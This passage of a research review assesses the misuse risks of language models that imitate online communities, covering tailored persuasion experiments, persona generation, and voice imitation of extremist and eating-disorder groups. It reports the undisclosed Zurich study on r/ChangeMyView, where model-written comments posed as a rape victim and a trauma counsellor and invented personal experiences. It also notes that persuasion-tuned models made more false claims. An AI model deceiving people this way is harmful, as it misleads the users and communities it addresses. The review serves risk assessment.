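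The formula also helps to estimate marginal risk. In the survey experiments, pooled human forecasts were about as accurate as GPT-4's, so a well-staffed propaganda office could already have made similar rankings by asking enough people. Bickley notes that combining human and machine forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so such an office would also benefit from the model. The model makes a larger difference to individuals and small groups with no panel of forecasters, who can now rank hundreds of drafts in an afternoon. Anyone can also test drafts without a model by posting several versions and comparing their likes and shares, but these measure attention, and a post can spread widely without changing anyone's intentions.

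### Flattened and caricatured groups

Models make two systematic errors when they imitate groups. They flatten a group when their answers vary less than its members' answers do, and they caricature it when they exaggerate how it differs from other groups. For example, if 60% of one community and 45% of another support a policy, a model that estimates 90% and 15% makes both errors. It understates the minority view in each community and widens the gap between them from 15 points to 75.

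Both errors persist in recent work. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look almost universal. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, had already named the lack of variety in GPT-3.5's answers. With one comment per post, each version of the Gemini models in *Handle with CARE* used between 112 and 139 different tones across all the posts, while the most upvoted real comments used 206.

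The errors are larger for some groups than for others. According to Bickley, GPT-4 predicted experimental results broadly well across American demographic groups, but was more accurate for white and Republican samples. He also warns that simulations may smooth over minority views, and that the gap between simulated and real opinion may be widest for marginalised communities and fast-moving events. The low scores for small forums in *CommunityBench* are consistent with this. If a group has written little, or outsiders have written more about it than its own members have, a model can only repeat the group's general reputation.

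A caricature makes it harder for a propagandist to persuade such a group. Messages based on it will appeal to views that many members do not hold, and may reveal that an outsider wrote them. Flattening also hides the internal disagreements that someone would need to find to split a community. This weakness is not a safeguard, though, because more data from the community can reduce it and an attacker can check a model's answers against real posts.

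The same errors do harm even without an attacker. A health office that tests a leaflet on simulated members of a minority may miss the objections that real members would raise and conclude that it does not need to ask them. An exaggerated gap between two parties can convince the supporters of each that the other side is more extreme than it is, which is the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues hoped for. A caricature is also more useful than an accurate model to someone who wants to turn outsiders against a community.

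A builder can check for both errors using data from any of the tests above. To detect flattening, the builder can compare simulated and real responses from the same community by the share of the most common answer or the number of distinct tones. To detect caricature, the builder can compare the gap between two communities in the simulation with the real gap. Builders should report these figures alongside the accuracy score and separately for each community, including the smallest, because the large groups that models imitate best dominate an average.

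## Estimating whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive

An accurate opinion model could help a propagandist tailor a message, or change it to suit the traits or opinions of its recipients, but the tailored message may not be more persuasive. Researchers test this by showing messages to real people and measuring what changes. Most of these experiments tailor messages to one person's age, politics or personality, and none uses a model trained on a community's posts. They still give a rough idea of how much such a model could add to a message's persuasiveness.

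### Choosing the right comparison

Suppose a tailored message raises support for a policy by five points compared with showing people nothing. If a message written for everyone would also have raised it by five points, the tailoring achieved nothing. Let $T$, $G$ and $C$ be the average support among people who receive the tailored message, the best general message and no message. Then

$$T - C = (T - G) + (G - C)$$

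Only $T - G$ comes from tailoring, so for someone reviewing an opinion model, it is the marginal risk. A propagandist can achieve $G - C$ without knowing anything about the audience, so researchers who report only $T - C$ attribute the whole effect to tailoring and overstate the danger.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran an experiment with all three groups and added a fourth. In July 2023 they had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words to 8,587 Americans, each arguing for one of four policy positions. Participants first gave ten facts about themselves, such as age, occupation, religion and party. Some then read a message written to suit between one and nine of those facts. Others read a message written to suit facts that were wrong for them, a message written for anyone, or nothing. The results,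 in points of support above the group that read nothing, were:

| Issue | Correctly tailored | General | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| All four, weighted | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

For NATO, whether tailoring appears to help depends on the comparison. The tailored message did 5.62 points better than no message and 4.66 points better than a wrongly tailored one, but 2.75 points worse than the general message.

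Across the four issues, the tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than the general ones, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.226). Working back from that P value gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.9 points, so the experiment rules out a large gain from this kind of tailoring but not a small one. In the later *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), the same two researchers agree that their result does not prove tailoring ineffective, and say that better models or other methods may well find an advantage. However, their general message was just what GPT-4 wrote without personal facts. A campaign that tested several general messages and kept the best one would have given tailoring a stronger message to beat.

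Other experiments use weaker comparisons. Harukawa (2021) found that choosing an advertisement to suit each viewer, compared with showing a random one, raised dislike of Joe Biden by 8.7 percentage points and lowered intention to vote for him by 7.1. Some of that difference may come from avoiding bad advertisements, which a campaign could also do by showing everyone the best one.

Tailoring can beat the best general message only if different messages work best on different people. In a hypothetical example, message A moves one community by 6 points and a second, equally large one by 3, while message B moves them by 3 and 5 points respectively. A is the best general message, averaging 4.5 points. Sending each community the message that works better on it averages 5.5 points, a gain of 1. Sending each community the other's message averages 3, a loss of 1.5. If A worked best in both communities,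 even perfect knowledge of them would not improve on sending A to everyone.

Hackenburg and Margetts cite a body of research in which political messages had broadly similar effects on different groups, which leaves little room for tailoring to make messages more persuasive. A propagandist also has to know which group prefers which message, and language models are worst at predicting differences between groups.

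### Written messages and advertisements

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin and colleagues found that tailored advertisements were clearly more persuasive than the best general one. They showed more than 23,000 Americans one video advertisement each, about either an immigration bill or universal basic income, and trained a model on the results to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. They then showed more than 5,000 new participants either the advertisement that had done best overall, a random one, or the one the model chose for them. Choosing by a single attribute, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall advertisement, according to a summary in MIT News, published by the lead university. If the best overall advertisement moved support by 3 points, the chosen ones would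 move it by up to 5.1.

Choosing advertisements by two, three or four attributes added nothing further. The gain differed considerably between the two policies, and shrank in a second experiment on a less common type of campaign. David Rand, a co-author, called the effect worth having but "clearly not mind control". The researchers had an advantage that few propagandists have, since thousands of real people had already reacted to the same advertisements. Rand told MIT News that political campaigns rarely get such reliable feedback, whereas a shop can see whether a customer bought the product.

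Several of the other positive results come from tailoring messages to psychological traits. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT match messages to people's psychological profiles, on subjects including exercise, the environment and charity. The matched messages were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones. The seven sub-studies had 1,788 participants in total, an average of about 255 each.

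*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) tested whether political advertisements are more persuasive when they match the reader's openness to experience, which is roughly a taste for the new over the familiar. British participants rated the persuasiveness of ten advertisements from 1 to 5 and took a personality test. With real Facebook advertisements, each standard deviation of mismatch in openness between reader and advertisement lowered the rating by 0.07 points among 440 people and by 0.08 among about 800 others. When GPT-3 had rewritten the advertisements to appeal to more or less open readers, the drop was 0.01 and narrowly missed statistical significance. With ChatGPT, the drop was 0.03 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.04).

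Simchon and colleagues describe these effects as rather small. They compared well-matched advertisements with badly matched ones, so their results don't show whether a good general advertisement would have done as well. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) later tested whether pop-up warnings that an advertisement might target the reader's personality would remove the effect. The matched advertisements kept an advantage in all three studies.

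In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked 400 people to choose between advertisements that a model and human writers had adapted to the same personality traits. They chose the model's 51.1% of the time, essentially a tie. When both sides instead used appeals meant for everyone, such as authority or popularity, 800 other people preferred the model's advertisements 59.1% of the time. These preferences don't show whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind.

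Two further experiments compared tailored messages with a general one, and in both tailoring gave little advantage. Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, broke climate messages into parts, such as an opening appeal and a policy on transport, and used a representative British survey to find which parts people preferred. They then showed new participants either a message tailored to each person or a general message made of the most popular parts. The general message raised support for net-zero policies from 42% to 52%. The tailored messages did better only among people who already favoured climate action.

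*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) measured donations to charity instead of opinions. Personalised appeals raised more than general ones in its second study but not in its first. Wrongly personalised appeals did worse than either in both studies, and the paper suggests that people find a message meant for somebody else less relevant than a general one. Messages tailored using an opinion model that caricatures a community would therefore risk doing worse than general ones.

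Sorace and colleagues found that messages people were predicted to dislike lowered their support by more than messages they were predicted to like raised it. They conclude that individual tailoring works better for dissuading or polarising people than for winning them over. An opponent of a climate policy, for example, could show each person only the parts that person dislikes. This result should worry reviewers more than the average gain, because propagandists often want to weaken or divide a group. Experiments that measure only successful persuasion would miss how much tailoring helps them do that.

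### Conversations

A model that talks with someone can respond to each objection, so several researchers expected tailoring to help more in a conversation than in a fixed text. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* listed this as an open question.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to settle whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. In the experiment, 900 people took part in timed online debates about American political and social questions, against either GPT-4 or another participant. Half the opponents of each kind received the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and party of the person they were debating. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

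When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a human without those facts (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). If 30% of people moved towards a human opponent, for example, that increase in the odds would raise the figure to about 44%. The comparison changes both the type of opponent, from human to machine, and the opponent's access to personal data. When GPT-4 didn't have the data, the odds were 21.9% higher than with a human opponent, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

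The test of tailoring therefore compares GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them. The original article reported that difference as significant (P = 0.04). In *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported that they had made a calculation error. The corrected difference in odds is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (P = 0.07). They now state that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalisation adds anything. It does not rule out an effect either, since the estimate is large and each condition had only 150 debates.

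In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) mistook the 81.2% figure for the effect of personalisation and used it to set their sample size. Their experiment, with 835 people, personalised every model-written text, so it cannot isolate the effect of tailoring. However, GPT-4's tailored texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did, which shows that personal facts alone do not make a text persuasive.

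*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest study. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, the newest being GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100.

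The team tried three ways of tailoring. The simplest gave the model the person's rating of the statement and their reasons for it in their own words. The second trained the model on earlier conversations labelled with this information and nine facts about each person's background and politics. The third used the same information to pick the most promising of several possible replies at every turn. Together they added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method in any experiment added more than one point. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so the gain from tailoring was about a twentieth of the average effect.

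Other changes increased persuasion more than tailoring did. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to persuade. Using a separate model to pick the most persuasive replies raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources can therefore build a persuasive model without a large company's help, but gains more by training it to persuade people in general than by tailoring its messages to each listener.

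These methods also lowered accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods themselves did not seem to make the messages more persuasive, since telling another model to invent facts produced no significant gain. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of everything they tested would move people by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

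Argyle's team, which introduced silicon sampling, reached a similar conclusion about tailoring with a different design. PsyPost (2026) reports that neither personalised messages nor interactive chats changed attitudes more than one generic message. The chat result conflicts with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message by the same model. Hackenburg's study deserves more weight here because it was larger. Its chats also lasted several minutes and contained many claims.

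### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they use different comparisons. The largest advantages are over a human debater, a mismatched message or a random advertisement. The gains over a good general message range from substantial for Tappin's chosen advertisements, to 0.43 points in conversation, to none.

Estimates of persuasion also depend on which outcome is measured. Simchon and colleagues asked participants how persuasive an advertisement seemed. They defend this measure with a review that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and measured attitudes or intentions, so the ratings account for about 17% of the variation in those outcomes. For this reason, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the ratings and the measured attitudes or intentions as separate outcomes. It describes recent experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent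 personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on how much they gave to charity.

Psychological data may be more useful than demographic data, because it is hard to predict from a person's age and party which arguments will convince them. That would explain why Matz and colleagues found a benefit and Hackenburg and Margetts did not. But the models in the conversation study had each person's own reasons for their opinion, which should be even more useful, and tailoring still added less than one point. This may be because people reveal a lot about themselves in any conversation. A model without personal data can still answer the objection it has just read, so the untailored conversations were already partly tailored.

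People are harder to persuade on some topics than on others. Support for renewable energy was so high at the start that no message had any clear effect. In the debates, the advantage of GPT-4 when given personal facts was no longer significant on the topics people felt most strongly about. Average effects therefore may not hold for the quarrels that keep an online community together, where members often have firm views and have heard the arguments before.

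A weak model may fail to tailor messages, as GPT-3 perhaps did in Simchon's study. A stronger model may still tailor them to an inaccurate picture of the audience. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 had learned one typical opinion for each group and so wrote to a stereotype, which some members found off-putting. Giving it more facts about the reader did not help, since each added attribute changed the effect by only 0.13 points (P = 0.20).

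Newer models could do better on both counts. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI*, a review from November 2026, concludes that recent experiments give stronger evidence for AI microtargeting than early ones did. The correction to the debate study weakens that conclusion, but the conversation study supports a small gain. None of the experiments described here tested how persuasive the strongest models of late 2026 are, so 0.43 points is an estimate for the models of early 2025, not an upper limit for newer ones.

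### From individuals to communities

Nearly all of this evidence concerns tailoring to an individual, whereas an opinion model of a community supports writing a single message for everyone in the group. Tappin's result comes closest to testing this, because sorting people by party is a way of grouping them. One attribute was enough, which suggests that a propagandist would lose little persuasiveness by writing for a whole group and would not need a file on each member. If so, privacy rules about individual profiles can't be relied on to prevent misuse.

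However, party supporters in a survey differ from an online community, and choosing among finished video advertisements differs from writing a new message with a model's help. A model trained on a forum's posts might reflect which grievances its members share or which sources they trust, information that a list of demographic facts lacks. Hackenburg and Margetts note that nobody had tested fine-tuned models for microtargeting. They also call for research on whether a model that matches a group's opinions more closely is better at persuading that group. If closer matching does not improve persuasion, a high fidelity score is weak evidence of this risk.

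A direct test would randomly assign consenting members of a community to read a message written with the community model, one written with a model of another community, the best general message, or none, on a topic where a change of mind does no harm. It would need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

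people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their answers. If that is 25 points on a 100-point scale (an assumed figure), detecting a one-point gain takes about 9,800 people per group, and a gain of 0.43 points takes about 53,000. Asking for opinions beforehand as well can lower these numbers considerably. Even so, the largest of the 20 Twitter communities that He and colleagues modelled has only 38,900 members. A builder whose trial of a few hundred people finds no benefit from the community model has therefore learned that the benefit is not enormous, and little else. An average over the whole community could also hide an effect on some of its members, a problem that *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* finds in much of the research on digital campaigns.

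None of the experiments above took place inside an online community either. The University of Zurich's covert trial did, on Reddit, and its comments had to pass as those of ordinary members.

### Small effects on many people

A gain from tailoring that is too small for most experiments to detect might still matter to someone who can reach a very large audience. Simchon and colleagues make this argument about elections, which a fraction of a percentage point can decide. They estimate that ads matched to personality would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000 than ads with a typical degree of mismatch.

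Their figure depends on what counts as persuaded. They simulated 100,000 ratings and counted how many more fell above the midpoint of the five-point scale when the mismatch disappeared. A person who crosses the midpoint has rated an advertisement as somewhat more persuasive, but may not have changed an opinion or a vote. The 0.43 points from the conversation study are an average movement on a 100-point scale, so it would be wrong to turn them into 430 people per 100,000. Everyone might move by less than half a point without anyone changing sides.

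Even where the outcome is a plain yes or no, the 1,000 extra people exist only if everyone sees the message, pays attention to it and stays persuaded. If $N$ is the intended audience, $d$ the extra share that tailoring persuades, $e$ the share of the audience that sees the message, $a$ the share of those who attend to it, and $p$ the share of the effect that lasts, then

$$\text{extra people persuaded} = N \times d \times e \times a \times p$$

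Suppose that in a hypothetical campaign, half the audience sees the message, a fifth of those people read it properly, and 40% of the effect remains when it matters. The estimate then falls from 1,000 people to 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 40.

The first two shares are close to one in experiments because researchers show people the message and pay them to take part. Outside experiments, attention is probably the harder of the two to get. Participants in the conversation study talked with the model for nine minutes on average, although two exchanges would have earned them the same fee. Hackenburg and colleagues nevertheless regard attention as perhaps the most important constraint on AI persuasion, because it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long political discussion with a machine. They questioned participants from their first experiment again after a month and found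 that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. That is a lasting change by the standards of political messages, but it is for the whole effect of talking with GPT-4o, and nobody measured whether the part due to tailoring lasts as long.

Opponents also respond to real campaigns, so the measured effects of past influence operations are a better guide to the total than this kind of multiplication. The argument from scale does have one sound premise, which is low cost. When a model can write a tailored message for almost nothing, even 40 people may be worth the effort, particularly to someone who can repeat the attempt every week.

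A small percentage gain persuades many people only when the audience is very large, so this argument is weaker when the target is a single community. In the largest of He's Twitter communities, one extra percentage point is 389 people before any losses, and in the community of 1,200 it is 12. To reach millions, a propagandist would have to build and check models of many communities, including the small ones that models imitate worst, and tailor messages that persuade each community better than the same general message would. A dozen people could still matter if they moderate a forum or lead a local group, but reaching them depends on knowing who they are, which is different from knowing what their community thinks.

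### Whether success with simulated people carries over

Some developers measure persuasion on simulated people instead of real ones, and tailoring looks much more powerful in those tests. In *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), ten models tried to change the mind of a simulated person with an invented personality and background. When the persuading model could read that person's profile, its persuasion score rose by 18.24% on average.

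The result is partly circular. DeepSeek-v3.2 played the simulated people by following their profiles, and it also judged how well the persuasion had worked. A persuader that reads the profile has access to the instructions its target is following, which it would not have with real people because they have no such instructions.

Han and colleagues checked their simulation against humans on a small scale. Five people wrote profiles of themselves and debated a fixed model, and simulations based on their profiles then debated the same model. Over 50 conversations, the average persuasion score was 4.94 out of 9 with the real people and 4.77 with the simulated ones, but the correlation between the paired scores was only 0.45. The simulation matched how persuadable people were on average but was much less reliable at predicting which conversations would persuade whom, and tailoring depends on that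 prediction.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, studied how beliefs change during a conversation. GPT-5 tried to persuade American participants, who rated their belief again after each GPT-5 message. About half barely changed their rating. Most of the others shifted a lot early on, then moved partway back.

Language models that simply played the listener did not reproduce these patterns. A model acting as judge rated real participants 80 out of 100 for human likeness and the ordinary simulated listeners about 64. A deliberately naive persuader also swayed the simulated listeners too easily. Moore and colleagues then built a listener that tracks several related beliefs separately and updates each in response to the arguments presented. It scored 81, so better simulation is possible, although seeming human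 is weaker evidence of accurate simulation than correctly predicting what a particular person will believe.

In their comparison, the ranking of persuading models also changed with the simulated listener. Someone who refines a message against one simulation may therefore be learning that simulation's weaknesses. Testing messages on a community model carries the same risk until real members have responded similarly to the same messages. GPT-4's forecasts of a message's average effect in a survey have passed this kind of check against real responses, but simulated conversations with particular listeners have so far passed only in part.

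## Assessing imitation of a community's voice and harassment

An opinion model can do harm even if it makes no message more persuasive. Someone could use it to write posts that pass for those of real members, deceiving the people who reply and giving everyone else a false idea of the group. Someone could also use it to infer who holds which opinions, and then abuse or expose those people. A model may be good at one of these tasks and useless for the other, because posing as a member requires a convincing voice and singling a person out requires a correct inference about that person.

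### Extremist text from GPT-2

In 2019, three years before CommunityLM, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether GPT-2 could learn the voice of violent extremists. The institute was one of the partners that OpenAI let study the model while it released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports the results.

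The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on four sets of text. The white-supremacist set contained the manifestos of mass shooters, and the jihadist set contained translated speeches by the leader of Islamic State. The anarchist set was mostly issues of a radical magazine, and the Marxist-Leninist set included works by Lenin and Mao. Each model then generated about 50 texts from the same opening phrase.

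The most distinctive words in each model's output matched its ideology, and an algorithm that groups texts by topic separated the four sets clearly. But both tests mainly measure vocabulary. The team's published jihadist sample has the right religious terms in sentences that make little sense. The white-supremacist model sometimes produced attacks on Christianity, apparently because one manifesto repeats arguments against it to rebut them. A model of an online community can make the same mistake, since members often quote their opponents.

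Newhouse and his colleagues planned to ask extremism experts and ordinary readers to tell the imitations from real texts, but had not yet done so. They tested Grover, a program for detecting machine-written news, on a small sample. It detected far fewer texts from the fine-tuned models than from plain GPT-2, but still rarely misclassified human writing as machine-written.

They had in mind drawing recruits towards an ideology and flooding ordinary conversations with extreme comments. They pointed out that what these comments say may hardly matter as long as they roughly answer the original post, so even a clumsy imitation could work. OpenAI was monitoring public forums at the time and found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical understanding. It found no direct misuse there, but could not see what governments or other well-funded groups were doing.

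### Political personas on small models

Language models no longer need fine-tuning to express a consistent political voice. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, gave four small models short descriptions of eight invented people, from far left to far right, each with a manner such as "aggressive" or "empathetic". Three of the models were open-weight, with 24 to 30 billion parameters, and run on high-end consumer hardware. The fourth was Gemini Nano, which Google builds into Chrome.

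The models wrote replies in 180 threads from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They answered either the original post or the comment that had changed the poster's mind. They produced 11,520 replies and never refused. A language model scored how well each reply matched the description, and the typical score was above 4 out of 5. The choice of persona affected the results much more than the choice of model.

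Responding to a counter-argument also made the replies more extreme. The table gives the share of replies from the four far-left and far-right personas that the judge rated both strongly worded and clearly partisan.

| Model | Reply to the original post | Reply to the winning comment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 49% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64% | 85% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 43% | 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 42% | 69% |

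A member who argues with such an account may therefore provoke more extreme replies, which matters for harassment as well as impersonation. But people also use harsher language in arguments, and Olejnik did not compare the models with human commenters.

Olejnik also concludes that models hold extreme personas more consistently than moderate ones. Part of that result comes from the scoring formula. If $A$ is the match with the persona's ideology and $I$ the strength of the language, both from 1 to 5, and $M$ is 1 when the reply contains typical partisan cues and 0 otherwise, then

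$$\text{score} = 0.6A + 0.3I + 0.1M$$

A far-right reply with full marks scores 4.6, but a moderate reply that matches its persona perfectly and is suitably mild ($A = 5$, $I = 2$, $M = 1$) scores only 3.7. The two personas whose scores varied most were both extreme, which is also evidence against the conclusion.

The judge was Qwen3 30B, one of the four models under test, and no human read the replies for the study. The model compared each reply with a few words of description, so a crude caricature could score as well as a believable person. The experiment shows that anyone with a good home computer can produce partisan comments in bulk. It doesn't show whether members of a particular forum would accept the author of those comments as one of them, which would have to be tested on those members.

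### The undisclosed accounts on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used more than 30 accounts to post comments written by language models on the forum r/ChangeMyView. They did not tell its users or moderators that language models wrote the comments. Posters there award a "delta" to replies that change their view, which gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion.

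Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of comment, which they assigned to posts at random. Some comments came from models given only the post. Others came from models also given the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had predicted from the poster's history on the site. The rest came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on replies that had won deltas, which made it in effect an opinion model of the forum's successful debaters.

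| Source of the comments | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| Models also given personal traits | 18% | 13–25% |
| Model trained on winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The draft claims that the models were three to six times as persuasive as people. It also reports that no user said they suspected AI had written the comments.

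The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it was over, and apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. The moderators published their answer on 26 April, and the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces it. In it, the moderators listed comments in which a model posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They had complained to the university and asked it to apologise and to advise against publication. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the planned arguments about values to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting the ethics commission again.

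The commission replied that it had formally warned the principal investigator and would review such studies more strictly, but had no legal power to stop publication. The university considered the risks minimal and the findings important enough to publish. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the study.

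Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university told the news site 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that this advice was not binding. The researchers had also falsely told the profiling model that the users had consented. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation at that point.

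The draft's figures are unreliable. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were not later deleted. If posters were more likely to delete discussions that annoyed them, the remaining ones make the models look better than they were. Assuming groups of equal size, the models won about 70 deltas in the 478 discussions, or 15%. If nobody awarded a delta in the deleted discussions, the rate across all 1,061 would be about 7%.

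The researchers also did not assign posts at random to models and people. They compared the models' comments, in discussions that had passed a filter, with whatever human users had written. Some of the models' comments relied on invented experiences, so users may have awarded a delta for a lie about the writer's life instead of a good argument. The experiment was still running, according to the draft, which never went through peer review.

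The comparison among the three kinds of comment is sounder, because the researchers assigned those at random. Tailoring comments to personal traits made almost no difference, which fits the small effects found in other experiments. The model trained on the community's own winning comments did about half as well as the others. This is evidence against the idea that imitating a community more closely persuades it better, but it is weak because the other two conditions used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B as well as GPT-4o, so the base models may account for some of the gap.

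The claim that users noticed nothing also needs qualifying. When the moderators informed the forum, only 13 of the accounts were still active. Reddit had removed the rest for breaking its terms of service, although it said it had not known about the experiment. The company later improved its automated detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

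The released comments are a better source on how the models posed as members. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of them. In 42.9%, the supposed author claimed an identity, such as a profession, ethnicity or experience of trauma, and 46.1% referred to the identity of the other person or of a group. A check of 100 labels found no systematic errors.

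Jaidka and Ahmed found disagreement in 93.3% of the comments and count it as another part of the accounts' signature. The forum requires every direct reply to a post to challenge it, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Their figures for human users come from earlier studies, not from the same threads.

The archive does not show which model wrote which comment, so outsiders cannot recalculate each condition's success rate or tell whether the community-trained model invented identities more often than the others. Ordinary commercial models wrote the comments in the other two conditions. This fact is more useful for judging marginal risk, because it shows that someone can pose as a member of a large, English-speaking debating forum without an opinion model.

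### Models of eating-disorder communities

An opinion model probably adds more when a community has its own slang and assumptions, as groups that discuss eating disorders often do. *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2024) presents models of six Twitter communities concerned with dieting and body image. One promotes eating disorders, another opposes them, and the others discuss subjects such as keto diets and weight-loss drugs.

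The team had a public-health purpose. Screening thousands of individuals for eating disorders would be impractical and possibly unethical, and harmful groups often use coded language that moderators miss. The team hoped that a model that imitates a whole community's voice could reveal which groups endanger their members without anyone diagnosing individuals.

The researchers collected 2.6 million tweets, grouped users by whom they retweeted, and fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3 on up to 10,000 tweets from each group. For comparison, they gave an ordinary model 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt. A person with expertise in online eating-disorder content compared 300 pairs of generated tweets and chose the fine-tuned model's tweet as the better match 248 times. The result is not due to copying, because the researchers had removed any generated tweet that closely resembled a real one. This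 is the most direct evidence described here that fine-tuning helps a model pass as a member, though it rests on one person's judgement.

To measure harm, two annotators with expertise in eating disorders read 360 tweets, a third real, a third from the prompted model and a third from fine-tuned models. They counted a tweet as harmful if it promoted or glorified unhealthy dieting or treated bodies as objects. They agreed moderately on whether a tweet was harmful, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They assigned the same kind of harm to only 41 tweets.

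Chu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models reproduced the mix of harmful themes more faithfully than the prompted model did. They sorted the 41 tweets into three themes for each of the three sources, an average of fewer than five tweets per combination. This is too few to tell how much more faithful the fine-tuned models were, or how they differed between communities.

A model of a group that glorifies thinness predictably writes tweets that do the same. Someone could produce such posts without limit and direct them at people who are already ill. A post may hurt a reader who is trying to recover without changing any of their opinions, so the persuasion experiments are of little help in assessing this risk. The added risk is lower inside these communities, which already contain plenty of harmful posts, than in recovery groups, where such posts are rarer and an outsider would need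 the right voice to be accepted.

A builder should have clinicians and, where they can take part safely, former members of the community review the model's output before sharing the model. Chu and colleagues consulted specialists, and they acknowledge that a malicious person could use their method to amplify harmful content.

### Singling people out for abuse

Harassers usually need to know whom to attack. In an openly political forum, they can read the names of the people who post. An opinion model is more useful to them when people do not state their views, because it can score how probable a text is, as well as generate text. If a comment is far more probable under one community's model than under another's, its author probably writes like members of the first community.

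The same comparison could identify dissenters, since their own community's model assigns their comments a low probability. It would do so unreliably, because an unusual spelling or a change of subject also lowers a comment's probability. Models that understate the range of opinion in a group make the problem worse, because a member with a minority opinion then looks like an outsider.

Simpler tools than opinion models already make inferences of this kind. *Among Us* (Corso, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who comment in r/conspiracy, a forum for conspiracy theories, can be recognised elsewhere on Reddit. For each of 22 mainstream forums, the researchers averaged 110 features of each person's vocabulary and style there and trained a standard classifier. The classifiers' median accuracy was 87%, compared with 50% for guessing.

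Corso and colleagues counted anyone who had written even one comment in r/conspiracy as engaged with it. They stress that this measures participation, not belief. Someone who commented once to correct a false claim about vaccines gets the same label as a committed believer.

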